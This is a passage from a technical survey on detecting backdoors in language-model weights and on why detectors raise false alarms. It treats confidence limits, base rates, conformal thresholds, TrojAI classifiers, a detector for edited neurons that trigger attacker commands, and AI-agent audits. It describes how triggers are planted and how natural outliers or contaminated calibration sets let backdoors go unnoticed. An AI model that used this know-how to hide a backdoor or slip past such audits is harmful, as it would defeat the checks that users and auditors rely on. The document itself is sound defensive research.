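*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the 95 percent upper limit on the false-positive rate is 21 percent. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models 5.5 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would require 2,995.

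A false-positive rate estimated from a few false alarms is also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues' best detector wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean models, or 9.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 26 percent. For Bulut's 7 false alarms in 320 clean models, the interval is 0.9 to 4.5 percent.

These limits assume that the clean models are independent, but variants of one base model often share natural outliers. If 13 clean models came from only five base models, and variants of the same base always received the same verdict, the effective sample size would be five and the upper limit would be 45 percent.

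Small null populations also distort z-scores. Khilar considers five clean fine-tunes enough to standardise each token's score. Suppose an auditor estimates a token's average and standard deviation from five models whose scores are normally distributed. The estimated standard deviation will sometimes be far too small by chance, so a sixth clean model has a 0.27 percent chance of a z-score above 6 for that token. In a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, about 133 would exceed 6 on average in a clean model. If the auditor knew the true averages and standard deviations, the expected number would be 0.00005. A ranking of tokens can still be useful, but the auditor can't use a normal table to work out how rare a z-score of 6 is.

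### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurately measured false-positive rate is not the chance that an alarm is wrong. That chance also depends on the prevalence π, the share of checkpoints that contain a backdoor. The share of alarms that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor and an auditor scans a million of them with Zeng and colleagues' detector, which has a TPR of 91.4 percent and an FPR of 9.7 percent. The detector flags 914 of the 1,000 backdoored checkpoints and about 96,900 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 107 is right. The next table gives the share of correct alarms at other prevalences, with Bulut's scan for comparison:

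| Prevalence | Zeng and colleagues' detector | Bulut's scan (TPR 85%, FPR 2.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.39% |

The top row is closest to the usual research setting. In the sets of language models that the TrojAI final report describes, about half the models have backdoors. Zeng and colleagues fitted their detector to a similarly balanced collection and flagged a checkpoint when its estimated probability of being edited reached 50 percent. If 1 in 1,000 checkpoints had a backdoor, a checkpoint exactly at that threshold would have about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one.

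An alarm still provides information. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1 to 0.93 percent, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 10,500. A second alarm from an independent scan with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 8 percent. But if both scans respond to the same natural outlier, the second alarm adds little information.

A detector with the same TPR would need an FPR of about 0.09 percent for half of its alarms to be right at this prevalence. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the FPR is that low would require testing about 3,300 independent clean models without a false alarm.

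The prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. The closest real data concern malicious code in model files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 and found 41 with malicious code, or about 1 in 2,560. They later found 105 more among 224,164 models. They found none among 40,000 models on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle. An earlier survey, *Models Are Codes* (2024), found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. These surveys did not look for backdoors in weights, which could be more or less common. An auditor who has a specific reason to distrust a supplier should assume a higher prevalence than one who scans a whole hub.

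The surveys do show how a low prevalence affects alarms in practice. Ali and Case ran four static scanners, which search files for suspicious code without executing it, on 10,000 of the models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious, so about one alarm in 71 was right. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' lists of dangerous code for harmless purposes. JFrog (2025), a company that sells a competing scanner, reported that more than 96 percent of the models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning on Hugging Face were false positives. (Pickle is a file format that can execute code when someone loads it.)

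The threshold has a large effect here too. *DITTO* (2026) collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 recent, popular pickle models. Only 21 had the label "unsafe", but 2,998 (34 percent) had the milder label "caution".

### Rates measured on one population

A false-positive rate depends on both the scan and the clean models used to measure it. Suppose the scores of clean models in one family are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If the auditor sets the threshold at 13, the false-positive rate is 0.13 percent. If clean models in another family average 12 with the same spread, the same threshold flags 16 percent of them. Differences between model families in massive activations, attention sinks and weight spectra could easily cause such a shift in a scan that responds to them.

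A different training recipe can have the same effect. In Khilar's experiments, a recipe mismatch caused the scan to flag 2 of 6 clean models. After Khilar rescaled every weight difference to the median size among the clean fine-tunes, the scan flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. That is encouraging, but with only six clean models, the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is still 39 percent. Khilar also cites work on LoRA adapters in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and thresholds did not transfer between the two sizes.

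An extreme case is DynaHug, a malware scanner that learns which system calls are normal when a model file loads. When Ali and Case tested the version trained on text-generation models, it flagged all 252 harmless files in a collection covering other tasks and software libraries. It also flagged all 84 malicious files, so its alarms did not distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. Ali and Case attribute the false alarms to the narrow training data. But in a separate test, DynaHug gave every input the same confidence score, so the training data may not have been the only problem.

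Researchers can check for such confounds with matched controls. *TokenScanner* (2026), which scans LoRA adapters for image generators, trained 120 benign adapters for each applicable attack, using the same settings as the backdoored ones but without the backdoor objective. If a scan flags these controls, it is probably responding to the training settings. If it flags only the backdoored adapters, the training settings don't explain its detections, but its false-positive rate on models trained with other settings remains unknown.

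### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods avoid any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The auditor computes the same score for n clean calibration models and for the suspect, and then calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1)

If the suspect is clean and comes from the same population as the calibration models, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that p is at most 1 percent is itself at most 1 percent, however heavy the tails are. With 199 calibration models, an auditor who wants an FPR of at most 1 percent would flag the suspect only if no more than one of them scored as high or higher. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) emphasises that this guarantee holds for finite samples and for any score, including the output of a machine-learning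 model.

With n clean calibration models, the method's smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 13 models can never give a p-value below 7 percent. An FPR target of 1 percent requires at least 99 models, and a target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. If an auditor calibrates on 99 models and flags any suspect that outscores them all, the average FPR is 1 percent, but the auditor's particular set has a 5 percent chance of giving an FPR above 3 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values computed from one calibration set are dependent. An unlucky set therefore raises the FPR of every later audit that uses it. The 2021 paper offers stricter p-values that account for this with high probability.

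An auditor who scans many checkpoints may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by lowering the p-value needed for an alarm as the number of checkpoints grows. If only one of 1,000 checkpoints stands out, that checkpoint's p-value must be 0.0001 or less to keep the false discovery rate at or below 10 percent. Getting a p-value that small requires at least 9,999 clean calibration models.

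None of these guarantees covers the true-positive rate, because the calibration set contains no backdoored models. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses missed backdoors more directly, but it screens inputs to a deployed model, limiting the share of accepted inputs that contain a trigger. Its proof assumes that inputs with a trigger never receive the most ordinary-looking scores, and the guarantee becomes exact only as the numbers of calibration and test inputs grow. At best, the bound on the excess error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many inputs. Collecting that many inputs may be practical, but it would be very hard to collect that many clean checkpoints.

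The hardest requirement to meet in a checkpoint audit is that a clean suspect come from the same population as the calibration models. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the test sample has the same distribution as the calibration data. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the suspect differs from the calibration models, whether because of a backdoor or because its model family has different natural outliers.

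Public fine-tunes of the suspect's own base model would be a better match, but some might contain backdoors. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why standard conformal p-values tend to become conservative in this situation. Backdoored models in the calibration set usually have high scores, which raises the threshold. The FPR then stays below its target, but the scan misses more backdoors. With 99 calibration models and a target of 1 percent, a single undetected backdoored model with a very high score could prevent the scan from flagging any suspect that scores lower.

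## Scans of a single checkpoint's weights

An auditor scanning a single checkpoint has no trusted base model to subtract from it and, in the strictest version of the scan, never runs the checkpoint. Most published scans of this type use a classifier trained on other models to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

### The TrojAI pipeline

The TrojAI programme tested such a scan on more kinds of models than any other project has. A team at the International Computer Science Institute built it. One member was Michael Mahoney, who also co-developed the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the pipeline has five steps:

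1. Take the weights of each layer and flatten any array with more than two dimensions into a matrix.
2. Compute statistics of each matrix, including its minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, kurtosis, norms, stable rank and largest singular values.
3. Join the results into one list of numbers that describes the whole model.
4. Train a classifier, such as a random forest, on the lists of many models labelled clean or backdoored.
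5. Give the classifier the suspect's list and obtain a probability that the suspect has a backdoor.

A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts models by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. If backdoored models tend to have slightly lower kurtosis in one layer, the forest can learn to use that difference, so a backdoor doesn't have to produce extreme values to be detected.

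Natural outliers dominate some of these features and hardly affect others. The next table illustrates this with a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix of independent normal weights whose standard deviation is 0.02. One column changes a single weight to 1.0, which is about as large as the largest weights in OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column instead adds one strong direction, with a singular value of 20, and spreads it evenly over all the weights:

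| Feature | Random matrix | One weight set to 1.0 | One strong direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Kurtosis | 3.00 | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| Frobenius norm | 134.3 | 134.3 | 135.8 |
| Largest singular value | 3.4 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Stable rank | 1,580 | 1,580 | 45 |

A single extreme weight determines the minimum or maximum, and a single strong direction determines the largest singular value and the stable rank. Ordinary training produces both extreme weights and strong directions. Neither has much effect on the mean, the median or the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

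A natural outlier that sets a matrix's maximum weight can cause missed backdoors as well as false alarms. If a clean model already has a weight of 1.0, a backdoor that raises another weight in the same matrix to 0.5 leaves the maximum unchanged. A false alarm is more likely when the suspect model belongs to a different family from the models used to train the detector. Suppose the clean training models all have a maximum near 0.11, the backdoored ones are near 0.3, and a decision tree places its threshold at 0.2. The tree would then classify a clean suspect with a natural weight of 1.0 as backdoored.

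### Results by round

TrojAI ran its tests in rounds, each with a new collection of models. The table lists the task the scanned models perform, so in the malware rounds the pipeline looked for backdoors in networks that classify files as malicious or harmless.

| Round | Task | AUC | Implied FPR at a TPR of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | 2% |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 63% |
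| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 2% |
| 15 | Natural language | 0.95 | 15% |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 15% |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | 2% |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | 68% |

Reese and colleagues give the AUC for this pipeline but no false-positive rates. The last column is a calculation that assumes the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation:

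FPR = Φ(1.28 − √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. These rates are only a rough guide, because real scores may not be normally distributed. But even a scan with an AUC of 0.95 can raise a false alarm for about one clean model in seven.

In the third malware round, the pipeline's cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 that a detector would score by always answering "50 percent." Reese and colleagues explain that the pipeline occasionally misclassifies a model with high confidence, but they don't say why it did so much worse in this round than in the two earlier malware rounds.

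Detection also became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger, which fits the earlier point that spare parameters can hide a backdoor. But Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into the trend. Larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting. The architectures they compared also differ in more than size. For example, a residual network may show clearer traces of a backdoor than another image model of similar size.

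The test conditions were fairly favourable for telling backdoors from natural outliers. In most rounds, the vision and language models were fine-tunes of standard pretrained networks, so clean and backdoored models with the same architecture probably shared most of their outliers. An auditor who scans unrelated checkpoints would not have this advantage. Reese and colleagues list "naturally occurring outliers" among the possible causes of false positives, but they did not measure how many false alarms they caused. They add that pruning and quantisation can alter weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor.

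The choice of clean models also limits what the results can show. Bulut points out that the clean models in some TrojAI rounds had spurious triggers in their inputs, which makes them a harder test than ordinary models. However, Bulut knows of no weight-based detector whose clean test models included a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. For example, a company might train a model to add a legal notice whenever a customer mentions one particular product. That rule might leave a trace in the weights similar to a backdoor's, and the false-positive rate on such models is unknown.

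### Linear classifiers

Another approach uses the weights themselves as features instead of summary statistics. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a linear boundary can separate clean from backdoored models with the same architecture. Their detector is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

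A network has too many weights to use them all directly, so the method first selects the 25 matrices or other weight arrays that best distinguish the labelled models, then takes from them the 1,000 individual weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. It also subtracts the weights of a reference model, if one is available, and then divides each array by its standard deviation.

Selecting so few weights from so many risks finding patterns that are due to chance. Suppose a network has 100 million independent weights, none connected with backdoors, and the auditor has 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. Each of the best 1,000 weights would still separate those 40 models with an AUC of about 0.9. Performance on the training models is therefore almost no evidence that a detector works. The TrojAI results are more reliable because the programme's server evaluated each detector on separate models.

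Huster and colleagues tested versions with and without a reference model, so their results show how much a single-checkpoint scan loses:

| Round | Task | AUC with reference | AUC without reference | AUC without reference, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
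| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Without a reference, the AUC in the language round falls from 0.97 to about 0.9. By the same calculation as before, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 90 percent would rise from about 8 percent to about 30 percent. A reference makes little difference in the reinforcement-learning rounds, because those models started from random weights and had no common ancestor.

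The last column uses a version that sorts each array's weights by size. Sorting helps with models trained from scratch, where the same neuron can end up in a different row each time. In an independent competition whose models all started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for simple digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a vision transformer that recognises traffic signs.

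Sorting also places natural outliers at the ends of the array, so a few outliers affect only a few entries. A classifier that relies on the middle entries should therefore be less affected by them than one that uses the maximum, although Huster and colleagues did not test this.

Their work also suggests that a backdoor doesn't necessarily make weights unusually large. They had expected backdoored models to have larger norms, since a small trigger must have a strong effect. But the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored image classifiers overlapped so much that the average norm was no better than guessing at identifying backdoored models. The norms did contain some information about backdoors, since a random forest that used the norm of every array separately reached 64 percent accuracy.

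The method needs about 50 training models to work well, and its performance depends on how closely they resemble the suspect model. In Round 13, which used different distributions and triggers for training and testing, the AUC fell almost to 0.5. In a smaller experiment with classifiers of clothing images, the sorted version still achieved AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00 when trained on one trigger and tested on another. However, the clean models in that experiment all came from the same training process, so it did not test a change in the null population.

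### Results for language models

The language models in these tests were much smaller than current chat models and performed narrower tasks. The statistics pipeline's AUC of 0.95 and the linear classifier's 0.90 to 0.97 come from round 15, whose models answer questions about a text. Earlier results were weaker. Another TrojAI team obtained an AUC of 0.77 on a language round from January 2022, using histograms of each layer's weights and singular values.

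A single outlier can also remove most of the detail from a histogram. Suppose 100 equal bins cover the range from the smallest to the largest weight. In the random matrix above, 95 percent of the weights would spread over about 35 bins. If one weight were changed to 1.0, the same 95 percent would fit into about seven. A fixed range avoids this but groups all the extreme values together.

Huster and colleagues looked more closely at round 9, which combined three tasks with three architectures, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Electra. Each combination had only about 23 training models, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. With additional models, the average AUC rose to 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better for DistilBERT and Electra than for the more complex RoBERTa. This fits the view that spare capacity helps to hide a backdoor, but the comparison covers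 only three architectures.

The weight-analysis chapter of the TrojAI report gives no detection results for generative language models. A different TrojAI method achieved an AUC of 1.00 on the April 2024 round of large language models, but it measured how strongly a model had memorised particular sequences, which requires running the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex architectures. The high AUCs from the other rounds are therefore not evidence that the pipeline would work on a downloaded chat model.

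An earlier failure supports the same conclusion. In 2021, Fields and colleagues found a trace of backdoors in the final layer of image classifiers. This layer has one row of weights for each class, and the row for the attacker's chosen class tended to contain larger positive weights. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same trace in models that classify source code. They used nine pretrained models, including CodeBERT and several versions of CodeT5, with backdoors that made the models label vulnerable code as safe or label unrelated programs as copies of each other.

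The weights for the two classes had nearly the same distribution in every model, although most of the backdoors worked reliably. Hussain and colleagues then trained only the final layer, which should have concentrated any trace of the backdoor there, and still found no clear shift. They suggest that the larger models spread the backdoor over more weights, and that triggers such as a harmless line of code need smaller changes than the image filters in the earlier work. They judged the distributions by eye and did not test a detector on clean models, so the study provides evidence of missed backdoors but no evidence about false alarms.

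Natural outliers could interfere with the TrojAI version of this scan, which adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If nine row sums run from 0 to 2 and the tenth, from the backdoored row, is 5, Q is 3/5, or 0.6, which is significant at the 5 percent level for ten values. If one of the nine is naturally 4.8, Q falls to 0.04 and the test misses the backdoored row. If the only outlier is natural, the test raises a false alarm. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in these weights depends on the architecture and the dataset, and suggest setting the threshold from known clean and backdoored models.

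Applying the test to a generative model would be harder still, because its final matrix includes rows for the rarely trained tokens described earlier.

### A detector tested on public language models

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on current language models. They made 114 edited checkpoints, 38 each from Qwen3.6-27B, Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Gemma-4-31B, by rewriting nearly inactive neurons so that a trigger makes the model produce an attacker's command. For comparison, they collected 103 unedited public checkpoints, including pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled models.

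Their detector computes five features of the last feed-forward layer and combines them with logistic regression. Two of the features came from studying how a language model identified edited checkpoints. Both use the norms of each neuron's three sets of weights, in W_gate, W_up and W_down:

- The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of the three norms, standardises the result across the layer using medians, and keeps the largest deviation in either direction.
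- Rank agreement ranks the neurons by each norm separately and looks for a neuron near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

The other three features are based on how the edits work, and all describe the neuron with the largest W_down norm. One is the norm itself. Gate and up alignment compares the directions of the neuron's two sets of input weights, and token alignment compares the direction of its output weights with those of the tokens in the vocabulary.

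The researchers trained the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean:

| Features | AUC | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | 0.76 | 29 of 35 (83%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Rank agreement | 0.78 | 30 of 35 (86%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Both of these | 0.87 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |
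| Largest W_down norm | 0.86 | 25 of 35 (71%) | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Gate and up alignment | 0.89 | 27 of 35 (77%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Token alignment | 0.94 | 27 of 35 (77%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |
| All five features | 0.98 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |

The clean set is a strength of this study because its models come from many sources rather than one training script. But the test included only 31 of them, so the full detector's false-positive rate is uncertain, as the confidence interval calculated earlier shows.

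The edited set is much less varied. All 114 edited checkpoints come from three base models, and the random split put close relatives in both the training and test sets. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise the bases. A classifier that only recognised the bases would have flagged all 35 edited test models. It would have wrongly flagged only the unedited bases and any close relatives among the 31 clean models, so it could have matched the reported result without detecting any edit.

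The detector's ability to recognize the base models is unlikely to fully explain its results, since its features measure extreme neurons and the edits were designed to give a few neurons a strong effect. Training the detector on edits of two base models and evaluating it on the third would be a better test. Zeng and colleagues did not report such a test and acknowledge that they evaluated the detector only on their own family of edits.

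### Did natural outliers cause the false alarms?

The study's appendix does not list the clean models that the detector flagged or the neurons responsible, so the cause of each false alarm is unknown. However, the feature definitions narrow down the possible causes.

Natural outliers, in the broad sense of unusual neurons produced by ordinary training, probably caused most of the false alarms from the three-projection sum. The score is the largest deviation of any neuron in the layer, so a high score in an untampered model means that the layer contains such a neuron. This explanation assumes that the public checkpoints were clean and that the fitted classifier treats higher scores as more suspicious. The score does not show what kind of neuron was responsible, or whether it was related to massive activations or super weights.

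The neuron could even be unusually small, because the score uses logarithms and counts deviations in both directions. If the summed log norms of ordinary neurons have a standard deviation of 0.3, a neuron whose three norms are all twice the typical size is about 7 standard deviations from the median, while one whose norms are all a tenth of the typical size is about 23 away. Weight decay can shrink a neuron that the model hardly uses, so inactive neurons are a plausible source of false alarms. Neurons that help remove a massive activation near the end of the network could also be a source, since this requires a very large output. Neither explanation has been tested.

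The rank-agreement score ignores how far apart the values are, so heavy-tailed norms cannot raise it on their own. In a layer of 12,288 neurons, the highest possible score is 3 × ln(12,288), or about 28. If the three rankings were unrelated, the highest score in a clean layer would typically be about 17. A much higher score requires a neuron that is extreme in all three norms. Clean models could easily contain such neurons, because a neuron that goes largely unused during training may shrink in all three matrices.

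The two features together flagged ten clean models, and the full detector flagged only three, so at least seven of the ten had unusual neuron norms but did not match the fuller pattern of an edit. The features that measure direction also raised fewer false alarms than those that measure size. This supports the idea that natural variation in neuron size was a major cause of the false alarms, although the direction features had another advantage because the researchers designed them for this type of edit.

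In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the product of an edited neuron's three norms must exceed a minimum value. A threshold below that value catches every edited neuron, but it catches only edited neurons if no unedited neuron exceeds it. The researchers have to assume this, because whether it is true depends on the clean model. The false alarms suggest that the assumption often fails in practice, though the tested score is not exactly the one in the proof.

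To find the cause of a false alarm, an auditor could identify the neuron behind it and check whether its weights are unusually large or small. Recomputing the score without that neuron would show whether the alarm disappears. Running the model would show whether the neuron is inactive or handles a massive activation. If the model's base version has the same neuron, fine-tuning did not create it.

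### Audits by AI agents

Zeng and colleagues also gave the checkpoints to two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent examined one checkpoint at a time, for up to two hours each, and judged it tampered, clean or undetermined. The agents had no reference weights and no information about the trigger. They could run the model as well as inspect its weights, so their audits were not purely weight scans.

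| Agent | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

Both agents had lower false-positive rates than the five-feature detector, but they also missed more edits. Their alarms were strong evidence of tampering, since Astra flagged edited models 75 times as often as clean ones, and Opus 5.5 did so 29 times as often.

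The usefulness of the audits depends on how an organisation treats checkpoints on which the agent reaches no verdict. If it rejects only checkpoints judged tampered, Astra's false-positive rate is 1 percent. If it accepts only checkpoints judged clean, it rejects all 217 when using Astra, which makes the audit useless. Under the same rule, Opus 5.5 rejects 7 percent of the clean models but accepts 41 percent of the edited ones. An agent can therefore have a low false-positive rate because it rarely gives a verdict, so a fair comparison has to include abstentions.

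Tanveer's scanner has the same problem. It can work without a reference model, though it too runs the suspect model. In a test on 22 checkpoints, it labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so its false-positive rate is 100 percent if "suspicious" counts as an alarm and 0 percent if it doesn't. Tanveer refined the decision rule on some of these models, so neither figure is an estimate for new ones.

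The scanner gives its strongest verdict only if the model produces suspicious content, such as a request to run a program. An anomaly in the weights is not enough, which probably explains why there were no false "backdoored" verdicts. The first five clean models received the lower verdict because of the rare-token and special-token anomalies described earlier and, in Phi-2, an activation anomaly whose cause is also unknown.

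Zeng and colleagues traced one false alarm to a specific natural outlier, an activation associated with an attention sink. Before the main audits, they asked one session of Claude Opus 5 to examine an edited copy of Nemotron-Terminal-8B and another to examine the original. The first session found all seven edited neurons, but the second mistook the activation for evidence of an edit and concluded that the original had been tampered with.

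This is direct evidence that a natural outlier can cause a false alarm, but it is a single case and the outlier was in the activations. The instructions for both sessions contained an example that happened to name the location of one of the edited neurons. That hint may have helped the first session, and it could have biased the second toward expecting tampering.

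## Scans of the change from a base model

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model keeps nearly all the extreme weights of its base. An auditor who has a trusted copy of the base can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model and scan only the difference, ΔW, which cancels the inherited outliers. But clean fine-tuning also produces outliers in ΔW, and these can cause false alarms too.

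### What subtraction removes

Suppose a base model has a super weight of 1.0 in a matrix whose other weights are around 0.02, and fine-tuning moves every weight by about 0.0001. The super weight is still 50 times as large as its neighbours in the fine-tuned checkpoint, but in the weight difference its entry is about the same size as theirs. This is probably one reason the linear classifiers of Huster and colleagues worked better on language models when they had a reference model.

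Subtracting the reference weights from the suspect's cancels inherited outliers only if both files use the same numerical format. If the reference is in 32-bit precision and the suspect is in bfloat16, rounding alone can change a weight just above 1.0 by up to 0.004, but a weight of 0.02 by at most 0.00006. The largest differences could then be at the positions of the inherited outliers.

If the auditor subtracts the wrong base, such as a separately trained model of the same design, the outliers of both models remain in the difference. If an attacker planted the backdoor in the base itself, subtraction removes the backdoor's trace along with the natural outliers.

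### Why clean differences have outliers too

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's own activations. When a matrix W computes y = Wx, the gradient for one token is g xᵀ, where x is the token's input to the matrix and g is the gradient at the output. After a few steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the weight difference is roughly

ΔW ≈ −η (g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + g_T x_Tᵀ)

The g's depend on the fine-tuning task, but the x's come from the base model. If many x's share a strong direction, ΔW will act strongly on that direction in every fine-tune of that base, including clean ones.

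Massive activations are an extreme case. In the earlier RMSNorm example, a token enters a block with one coordinate near 64 and the rest near 0.02, so its contribution to the gradient is about 3,000 times as large in one column of W as in the others. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's usual size, so the weights change by much more similar amounts. It is an open question whether massive activations cause outliers in real weight differences.

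Khilar measured the general effect and found a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two clean fine-tunes, so one model's scores account for about 61 percent of the variance in the other's.

An auditor might try to reduce false alarms by deleting the strongest directions from the difference between a checkpoint and its base model. Khilar tried this in an early experiment with three models that shared one trigger, the word "protocol". With only the base subtracted, the trigger ranked first, third and fifth in the vocabulary in the three models. After the five strongest singular directions were also removed, it ranked about 34,000th, 3,400th and 22nd. The directions that all fine-tunes share evidently also contained much of the backdoor's trace.

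### A score for each token

Khilar's solution was to keep those directions and measure how much each token's score normally varies. The raw score of token k at one place in the network is

σ(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ΔW_M x[k]‖

Here x[k] is the vector that reaches the layer when token k ends a short text. Khilar obtains it by running the trusted base model with the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. The scan does not run the suspect model. The matrices M are those in the attention and feed-forward blocks that take the residual stream as input.

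The reference in this calculation is a clean fine-tune of the base, so the subtraction cancels part of what fine-tuning normally changes as well as the base's own weights. The next step standardises the score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Khilar computes the same score for every pair of clean fine-tunes to get the average μ(k) and the standard deviation s(k), so five models give ten pairs. For example, if a common token scores 10 in the suspect but averages 9.8 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z-score is 0.5. A rarer token that scores 2 has a z-score of 10 if its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.1.

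To limit the distortion from such a small null population, Khilar raises the lowest fifth of the standard deviations to the 20th percentile. The estimates are still rough because the ten pairs come from only five models.

The scan repeats this calculation for attention and feed-forward blocks in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest z-score. It then returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar added this condition because punctuation and word fragments otherwise dominate the top of the ranking, so standardising evidently does not remove all the uninteresting outliers. The condition would make the scan miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

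The scan recovered part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Their training data also included decoy phrases that did not change the models' behaviour, such as "Quartz tally:" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The scan ranked a trigger token above the decoys every time. If the 14 results are independent, the 95 percent lower limit on the recovery rate is 81 percent. However, the models used only six trigger phrases, and if the scan always succeeds or always fails on models that share a phrase, the limit is 61 percent.

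Standardising was essential in tests of three trigger designs, where recovery fell from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3 without it. In an earlier version of the scan, however, raw scores found 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2-360M and 3 of 3 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but 0 of 3 in both GPT-2-medium and Pythia-410m. Standardised scores found all three triggers in each of the last two models. The base model's own structure therefore interferes with the scan more in some models than in others.

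In a test of six trigger designs, the scan found every trigger, whether the clean fine-tunes were trained on the suspect model's task or an unrelated one. This makes the method more practical, since an auditor may not know exactly what data the supplier used.

### False alarms when the learning rate differs

Every ranking has a first token, even for a clean model, so the 14 recoveries do not show how often the scan would raise a false alarm. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the model's highest z-score with the highest score among clean models that were not used for the standardisation. This test produced the two false alarms among six clean models described earlier, both for models that Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

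The formula suggests why. Suppose every clean fine-tune changes the response to a token by 10 units in a shared direction and by 1 unit in a direction unique to that model. The difference between two such models is about 1.4 units, because the shared part cancels. If the suspect's change is a quarter as large in both directions, 7.5 units of the shared part remain in the difference. The token then looks unusual because the shared part, which lies along the base model's favoured directions, has not fully cancelled.

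Khilar's two false alarms exceeded the threshold by only 5 and 6 percent, so the real effect was much smaller than in this example. But rescaling each model's change to the typical size removed both, which fits the explanation. It also reduced the score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. Khilar did not identify the tokens behind the two false alarms, so their link to shared directions is an inference.

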